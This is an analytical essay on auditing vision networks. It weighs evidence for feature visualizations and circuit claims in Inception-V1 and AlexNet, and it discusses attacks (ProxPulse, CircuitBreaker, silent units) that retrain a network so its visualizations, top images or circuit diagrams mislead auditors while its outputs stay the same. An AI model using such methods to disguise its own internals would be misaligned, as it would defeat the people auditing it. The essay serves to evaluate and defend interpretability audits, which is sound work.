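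After Nanfack and colleagues lowered activations on the original top images in conv5, W averaged 0.048, and a similar ratio based on the content of the top images averaged 0.963. In the most suspicious case they could find, channel 163 of the altered network resembled the original network's channel 193, but the original network already had another channel very similar to 193. They conclude that features hardly moved between channels.

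This is convincing for moves from one channel to another. A few moves could still go unnoticed in an average, and Nanfack and colleagues concede that their measures may be imperfect, because confirming them would mean inspecting every channel. The test also can't detect a feature that has spread across several channels, none of which resembles the old one by itself.

### Guarantees for labels based on sampled photographs

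If neither the visualization nor the top images can be trusted alone, an auditor can measure the unit on a large random sample of photographs. Some methods use such a sample to choose a label for the unit, such as "cat" or "shiny blue feather". They score each candidate label by comparing the unit's activations with the label's presence in the photographs, then choose the label with the best score. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng work out how far that score can differ from the label's score on all photographs of that kind.

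Their theorem assumes that the list of candidate labels is finite and that the photographs are independent random draws from the population of interest. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of photographs on which the unit fires when the label applies and stays silent when it doesn't. With m candidate labels and n photographs, the measured accuracy of every label is within

r = √( ln(2m/δ) / 2n )

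of its true accuracy, except with probability δ. For 1,000 labels, 50,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.01, or one percentage point. The winning label is then at most about two points worse than the best label on the list. Halving the error takes four times as many photographs.

Accuracy has a tight guarantee but can be misleading when a label is rare. Each ImageNet class makes up one validation photograph in 1,000, so a unit that never fires agrees with the label "wolf spider" 99.9 percent of the time. Such a unit would not score well on AUROC, but the AUROC's guarantee is much looser for rare labels because n in the formula shrinks to nρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of photographs that fit the label. With ρ = 0.001 and the other numbers unchanged, r is about 0.33, so even a perfect measured AUROC of 1.00 would guarantee only 0.67. Collecting more photographs that fit the label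 would tighten the guarantee. In simulations with a label this rare, Yan and colleagues found that precision, the share of the unit's firings that fit the label, settled much faster than the AUROC.

The label a unit receives can change with the photographs used. A common labeling method gave one ResNet-50 unit the label "python" with 100 photographs, "sculpture" with 1,000, "reptiles" with 10,000 and "python" again with 50,000. One way to measure this instability is to resample the available photographs 100 times, repeat the labeling each time, and report a set of labels that covers most of the runs. For ResNet-50, the common labeling method needed about three labels on average to cover 90 percent of the runs.

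They give a guarantee for these sets too, provided that the right label is on the list and beats all others by a clear margin. I would use this guarantee only as a rough guide, because the proof treats the 100 runs as independent. The runs all reuse the same photographs, so an unrepresentative collection could skew most of them at once.

The main guarantee holds for any network, including an altered one, as long as the sample is independent of the alteration. It is consistent with the theorem that the maximum of a function reveals little about the rest, because a labeling method has thousands of inputs and only has to be right on average, whereas the theorem's decoder has two inputs and must be right everywhere.

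For the same reason, the guarantee covers only the population that the photographs came from. Yan and colleagues mention a unit in a chest X-ray network that people take for a detector of lung opacity when it responds to markings specific to a hospital. If the markings and the disease occur together in the sample, both labels will score well, and the guarantee will be correct for X-rays like these. The disease label could still fail at another hospital. Synthetic images are a more extreme case. A silent unit's added part contributes nothing on ordinary photographs, so testing more of them can't show what it does on other images. Very rare inputs are also a problem, since a unit that behaves differently on one photograph in ten million has almost the same average score as one that doesn't.

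### Checks and adapted constructions

Geirhos and colleagues expect a cycle like the one in research on adversarial examples. Once people know about a particular way of fooling visualizations, it is easy to develop a way to detect it, but a deceiver can then switch to one of many others. Something like this has already happened with visual circuits. Nanfack and colleagues found that at least half of the channels in a circuit remained there after ProxPulse, so circuits might have been a useful check. But in the same paper they introduced CircuitBreaker, which manipulates the circuits as well.

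Some checks are easier for a deceiver to evade than others. A list of suspicious layers helps only against known additions, and a comparison with the top ten images fails if someone changes those too. Testing predictions about responses to new photographs is much harder to evade, because it measures the behavior that the visualization is supposed to indicate. For the hypothesis that a feature detects penguins to pass, the feature would have to respond to penguins in the photographs, and the visualization would then be correct about them. The auditor should select the photographs after the company has handed over the network, so that nobody can tune the network to them.

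Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualization for exploration, not confirmation, and always combining it with other methods, including photographs from a dataset. They warn that even this combination may be unreliable, since Nanfack and colleagues were able to manipulate the top images. They also conclude that visualizations are not a reliable auditing tool for a third party that did not train the network. That seems right if the auditor does no further testing after looking at the visualization. But a visualization can still suggest a hypothesis that no one would have thought of from the photographs, and if the hypothesis is false, the auditor loses little more than the time spent testing it.

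## Judging circuit claims that rest on visualizations

A visual circuit is a part of a vision network proposed to explain how one unit, the circuit head, computes its response. Published diagrams often show each earlier unit as a feature visualization and each connection as a line. A misleading visualization can therefore undermine the explanation even if every connection in the diagram is correct. How much it does so depends on what other evidence supports the circuit.

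### How a curve circuit is argued for

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argues that people can read algorithms from the weights of Inception-V1. One of its examples is a family of curve detectors in an early layer. Each unit responds to curves in one orientation with a radius of about 60 pixels, and together the units cover all orientations.

Curve detectors get much of their input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. The connection between two units is a 5 by 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. If both units prefer the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, surrounded by weights that are negative or close to zero. If they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. Olah and colleagues conclude that the later unit responds to a short tangent curve at each point along a longer one.

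That conclusion depends on knowing that the earlier unit detects short curves, which the weights between the two units can't show. Olah makes the same point in the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, saying that we have to understand the units before we can understand the weights. The talk describes visualizations as "variable names" for units. Bad variable names don't change how a program runs, but they mislead anyone who reads it.

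For example, suppose that a head computes

H = max(0, 2a + b − 3c)

and that a diagram labels a as "window", b as "wheel" and c as "dog". A photograph with a = 3, b = 2 and c = 0 gives H = 8, whatever the labels are. But if unit a really responds to fur in photographs, the head responds to fur and wheels, and it is wrong to call it a car detector.

### What survives a false picture

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the curve detectors detect curves. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) covers several of them in detail, mostly for a single unit, 3b:379. The last column of the table is for the hypothetical case in which none of the visualizations of this unit and its neighbors reflect how the units respond to photographs.

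| Evidence | Finding | If the visualizations are decoupled |
|---|---|---|
| Visualizations | Optimized images reliably show curves | Fails |
| Dataset examples | Strongly activating photographs contain curves in the right orientation | Survives |
| Rotated photographs | As a photograph turns, one unit stops responding and the next one starts | Survives |
| Synthetic stimuli | Drawn curves activate the unit near its preferred orientation | Survives in part |
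| Weights from earlier units | Positive weights lie along a curve | The numbers survive, but not their interpretation |
| Weights to later units | Units for circles and spirals use the curve detectors | The numbers survive, but not their interpretation |
| Handwritten weights | A network with weights set by hand responds much like the original | Survives, but shows only a possible mechanism |

The dataset evidence is unusually thorough. Without seeing the activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images without curves. The images came from all parts of the unit's activation range, and the labels matched the activations well. When images are weighted by activation, curves and imperfect curves make up 55 percent of the unit's output.

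Cammarata and colleagues attribute much of the other 45 percent to labeling errors, because many of those images contain faint curves. But they found the faint curves with a technique that applies feature visualization to the earlier layer's units. If those units were decoupled, this part of the defense would fail, leaving only the 55 percent as evidence.

Drawings of curves rule out that unit 3b:379 is a clock detector, because some of them raise its activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Photographs alone might suggest a clock detector, since many of those that most activate the unit show clocks. But drawings, like feature visualizations, aren't natural images. A silent unit might respond to a drawing that activates the original unit this strongly, and a fooling circuit's classifier might classify a drawing as a visualization. Rotated photographs are safer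 evidence because they stay closer to natural images.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of artificial units by hand. These units approximate the original units across a range of radii and orientations. This shows that the proposed algorithm can produce the behavior, but another algorithm might produce it too.

### Why the authors combine several kinds of evidence

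Olah and colleagues support their claims with both visualizations and dataset examples. They regard the two together as already quite a strong argument, because the visualization shows what causes the unit to activate and the examples show how it behaves in practice. Cammarata and colleagues warn that a unit may behave quite differently at moderate activations than its visualization suggests. They therefore use many methods, reasoning that "if every perspective shows the same story, it's unlikely we're missing something big."

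Agreement between methods is a good argument for a circuit claim when the methods can fail independently. If two methods each mislead in 10 percent of cases and their failures are independent, both mislead in only 1 percent. If one fault causes both failures, both mislead in 10 percent. Visualizing features, interpreting weights and searching for faint curves all depend on the same pictures, so they count as fewer than three independent methods. Hand-labeled photographs and rotated photographs add much more evidence.

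Olah and colleagues also point out that circuit claims are falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited. Testing such a prediction is probably the best protection against a misleading visualization, because the result of the edit doesn't depend on how anyone labeled the units.

### Finding a circuit by pruning

Researchers chose the nodes of these early circuits by hand. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, automated the choice. Their method selects kernels, the small grids of weights that each connect one channel to one channel in the next layer:

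1. Run photographs through the network and score each kernel by its estimated effect on the head.
2. Add up each kernel's scores over all the photographs.
3. Keep the kernels with the highest scores and set the rest to zero, without retraining.
4. Check that the head still responds to the photographs as it did before.

The scores are necessary because there are too many combinations of kernels to try. One AlexNet unit has 12,864 kernels leading to it, and there are about 4 × 10⁴³ ways to choose 13 of them.

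One of the scores averages the following quantity over the weights w in a kernel, where f is the head's response:

|w × ∂f/∂w|

Multiplying a weight w by the gradient of f with respect to w estimates how much f would change if w became zero, assuming that f changes linearly with w. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 4 scores 2, while a weight of 3 with a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.3, so the larger weight matters less to this head.

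Hamblin and colleagues tested 60 random units in each of several networks, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared each unit's activations before and after pruning by Pearson correlation, which is 1 when one set of activations is an increasing linear function of the other. Choosing kernels by gradient-based scores preserved the responses better than choosing them by weight size or at random. The number of kernels needed varied widely. Some units kept their responses with only 0.1 percent of the kernels, while others lost them after much less pruning. One weakness of the check is that it used the absolute value of the correlation, so a circuit that reversed every response would pass.

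A circuit of 13 kernels was enough to produce activations highly correlated with those of the AlexNet unit conv3:56. The circuit mainly detects a magenta dot to the right of center, although the unit's original visualization suggested something far more complex. Hamblin and colleagues therefore visualized the units in the diagram as they behave in the pruned circuit, not in the full network.

The choice of photographs also affects the circuit. Another AlexNet unit responds to both terrier faces and metal cylinders. Pruning with terrier photographs gave a circuit that kept the response to terriers but lost much of the response to cylinders, and pruning with cylinder photographs did the reverse. When Hamblin and colleagues split the mixed photographs at random, the two halves gave nearly the same circuit, so the difference between the terrier and cylinder circuits came from what the photographs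 showed.

Scoring kernels on photographs should also help against the silent units that Geirhos and colleagues built. A silent unit still outputs zero on photographs after a tiny change to its weights, so its kernels score exactly zero. Pruning would remove them first, which should restore the head's original visualization. Nobody seems to have tried this on silent units, but a similar repair worked on a retrained network.

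### Circuits after ProxPulse

Nanfack and colleagues applied the pruning method to AlexNet after ProxPulse had changed the visualizations and top activating images of a whole layer. For the head conv5:37, they drew the four highest-ranked channels in each earlier layer. At least half of the original top four in each layer remained in the top four, mostly with similar visualizations. Across ten random heads in conv5, the kernel rankings before and after the change correlated strongly.

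Keeping only the top 30 percent of kernels restored the head's original visualization, so the false picture evidently depended on kernels that matter little for photographs. An auditor could visualize a unit before and after pruning and treat a large difference as a warning. A difference wouldn't prove tampering, because pruning an ordinary network also changed the picture of conv3:56.

Nanfack and colleagues describe the circuits as fairly robust to ProxPulse, but that is not clearly a strength. Circuits with heads in conv4 kept at least half of their channels, even though ProxPulse had greatly changed how conv4 channels ranked photographs. A circuit diagram can therefore stay mostly the same while the head's behavior changes, so a stable circuit is weak evidence that a unit still does what it did before. One likely reason for the stability is that the scores ignore signs, so a kernel that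 switches from exciting the head to inhibiting it can keep its rank.

### CircuitBreaker

Nanfack and colleagues then developed CircuitBreaker, which targets the circuit itself. It retrains the network to lower the scores of the highest-ranked kernels while preserving the network's outputs and the head's visualization. They applied it to ten heads in each of three AlexNet layers, one head at a time, and drew circuits from the top 60 percent of kernels.

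The new diagrams shared few channels with the old ones, and both looked plausible. AlexNet's accuracy stayed at about 56.5 percent. Pruned circuits also preserved the head's responses about as well as they did in the original network, especially when they kept more than half of the kernels.

The published 2026 version by Nanfack and colleagues reports that the correlation between old and new kernel scores fell from nearly perfect to about 0.6. If this is Kendall's rank correlation, as in the 2024 version, about 80 percent of kernel pairs kept their order. This is a moderate change overall, but a diagram that shows four channels per layer depends only on the top of the ranking.

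Nanfack and colleagues judged altering many circuits at once to be less effective than altering one at a time. When they targeted 30 heads in conv4 together, accuracy fell to 55.83 percent, the correlation was again around 0.6 in the earlier layers, and one of the two circuits they show barely changed. An auditor who examines many heads therefore has a better chance of finding an intact circuit than one who examines a single head chosen by the company.

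The evidence that the head stayed the same is weaker than it looks, because the 2024 paper doesn't make clear which networks it compared when testing the head's responses. According to the caption, the test compared the altered network with the original, but the main text could describe a comparison between pruned and unpruned versions of the altered network. Only the first comparison would show that the head still responds to photographs as it did before the alteration.

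To measure changes in the pictures, Nanfack and colleagues used a ratio:

R = (highest similarity of a unit's new picture to any old picture in the layer) / (similarity of its new picture to its own old picture)

As stated, R can't fall below 1, because the unit's own old picture is among the candidates in the numerator. Yet most of the reported values are below 1, which makes sense if the numerator includes only units from the original circuit. For example, if a unit that is new to the circuit has a similarity of 0.70 to the closest picture in the old circuit and 0.95 to its own old picture, R is about 0.74. But the head belongs to both circuits and is the only unit at its level, so its R would always be 1, even if its picture had changed completely. Whether the head's picture changed must then be judged mostly by visual inspection. In one conv5 example, the new picture kept a circular outline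 but was otherwise less similar to the old one.

### A false explanation or a different network

Nanfack and colleagues conclude that circuit-based interpretations lack stability and uniqueness. But CircuitBreaker changes the weights, so the network may compute the head's response differently afterward. The new diagram would then correctly describe the altered network. A circuit is supposed to explain how a network produces a response, and two networks can produce the same response in different ways.

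The new diagram could also be false, because a gradient can miss a kernel's real effect. Suppose part of a network computes

h = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), with x = wa

As x = wa increases, h rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. With w = 3 and a = 1, x is 3 and h is 1. The gradient of h with respect to w is zero at this point, so w gets a gradient-based importance score of zero, even though setting w to zero would reduce h from 1 to 0. Retraining that pushed important kernels into such flat regions would lower their scores without making them less important.

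Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by removing kernels from the altered network and measuring the head's response to new photographs. They would remove the kernels that appear only in the old diagram, then those that appear only in the new one, then both groups together. As a control, they would remove the same number of random kernels.

| Kernels removed | New diagram is true | New diagram is false | Either route is enough |
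|---|---|---|---|
| Old diagram only | Small change | Large change | Small change |
| New diagram only | Large change | Small change | Small change |
| Both groups | Large change | Large change | Large change |

In the published measurements, the pruned circuits preserved the head's responses, which suggests that the new scores still identify kernels that matter. But a circuit with 60 percent of the kernels can include many that CircuitBreaker moved down the ranking, so this result doesn't test whether the few channels in the diagram matter. If the new scores were badly wrong, pruning much further should damage the altered network's head more than the original's.

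A fair test would also need to account for ordinary variation between circuits. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, repeatedly searched for circuits for the same class in the same network, using different photographs. The resulting sets of connections had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.6 to 0.8, so two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 75 to 89. Żukowska and colleagues interpret this as redundancy in the network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that the way researchers disable parts of a network can also change which circuit they find. Retraining AlexNet without trying to alter any circuit would show how much of the change is specific to CircuitBreaker.

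If the computation really changed, CircuitBreaker shows that a circuit found in one network may not apply to another that behaves almost identically, not that pruning gives false explanations. This still matters to an auditor, who can't assume that a company's retrained AlexNet works like the published one.

### Judging the dog-head circuit

A more ambitious example from *Zoom In* spans four layers of Inception-V1. Olah and colleagues argue that the network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two pathways that inhibit each other. Later units respond to heads facing either way.

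| Part of the claim | Main evidence | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Early units for each direction | Visualizations and mirrored weights | Plausible, but the labels need testing on photographs |
| The pathways inhibit each other | Negative weights | Reliable as a fact about the units, whatever they detect |
| A unit for right-facing heads with necks | Visualization, weights and a removal experiment | Best supported |
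| Units for heads facing either way | Visualizations, photographs and weights | Good evidence for dog heads, less for the way the network combines the directions |
| These pathways are the whole explanation | None | False, since Olah and colleagues mention more direct pathways |

In Olah's talk, removing the unit for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This result would hold even if the unit's visualization were false. But the slides include no numbers and no results for animals facing left. If accuracy fell equally for both directions, the unit would just be generally useful.

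Flipping photographs would be an easy way to test the labels. A mirror image of a dog in profile has the same fur, colors and background, but the head faces the other way. A unit that detects left-facing heads should respond more strongly to the left-facing copy, and its right-facing counterpart to the other. A unit that responds to grass instead should respond about equally to both, whatever its visualization shows.

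Nobody is known to have altered Inception-V1 to mislead readers, so it is reasonable to accept that the network partly separates the two directions. The labels of the early units remain hypotheses. If a company under audit supplied the network, the auditor should treat every label as unknown until its unit passes a test like the flipping test, and should repeat the removal experiment on the company's copy.

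### What newer circuit research uses instead

Several circuit studies from 2025 and 2026 rely less on synthetic pictures and more on interventions. Żukowska and colleagues identify circuits in vision transformers without visualizing any units. They pair each photograph with a copy in which a program has replaced the object with plausible background. They then test each connection by replacing its signal with the signal from the copy. If the score for the correct class hardly falls relative to other classes, they drop the connection. For a component v, the input becomes

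input to v = Σ [i × r(x) + (1 − i) × r(x′)]

The sum runs over the components that feed v. Here r(x) is a component's signal for the photograph, r(x′) is its signal for the copy, and i is 1 if the circuit includes the connection and 0 otherwise.

In a transformer trained on ImageNet, circuits with fewer than 10 percent of the connections kept nearly perfect accuracy on their class. Żukowska and colleagues also used circuits to defend CLIP against images with misleading words written on them. Weakening the relevant signals reduced the success rate of attacks with large text from 39.1 to 2.8 percent, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 percent. Random circuits of the same size did not have this effect. These results are good evidence that the circuits causally affect the models' outputs, but they don't show what each component detects.

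Measuring only the final output can also miss mistakes inside a circuit. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) therefore also removes units in one layer and measures how much the activations of later units in the circuit fall. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) compares the effect of removing a circuit's neurons with the effect of removing the same number of random neurons. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), suppressing Mars features and activating Earth features changed both the later features and the model's answer to ones about Earth.

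Some of this research replaces the network's units with features that are easier to label. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that imitates one layer of the original network using a set of features, only some of which are active at a time. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) labels these features by matching them with concepts that annotators marked in images. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) extends the approach across layers. Labels from annotated images avoid the main problem with synthetic pictures, but a transcoder only approximates the original layer, so a circuit found in it may differ from the network's own.

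Flovik still uses visualizations, but also edits the weights to test what a feature does. Suppressing a "church" feature in ResNet-18 reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on other classes. If the label had been wrong, suppressing the feature would probably have reduced accuracy on some other class.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a circuit's components stay the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset used to find it. That would help with the variation that Żukowska and colleagues observed between samples. The guarantee doesn't cover changes to the network's weights, such as those CircuitBreaker makes.
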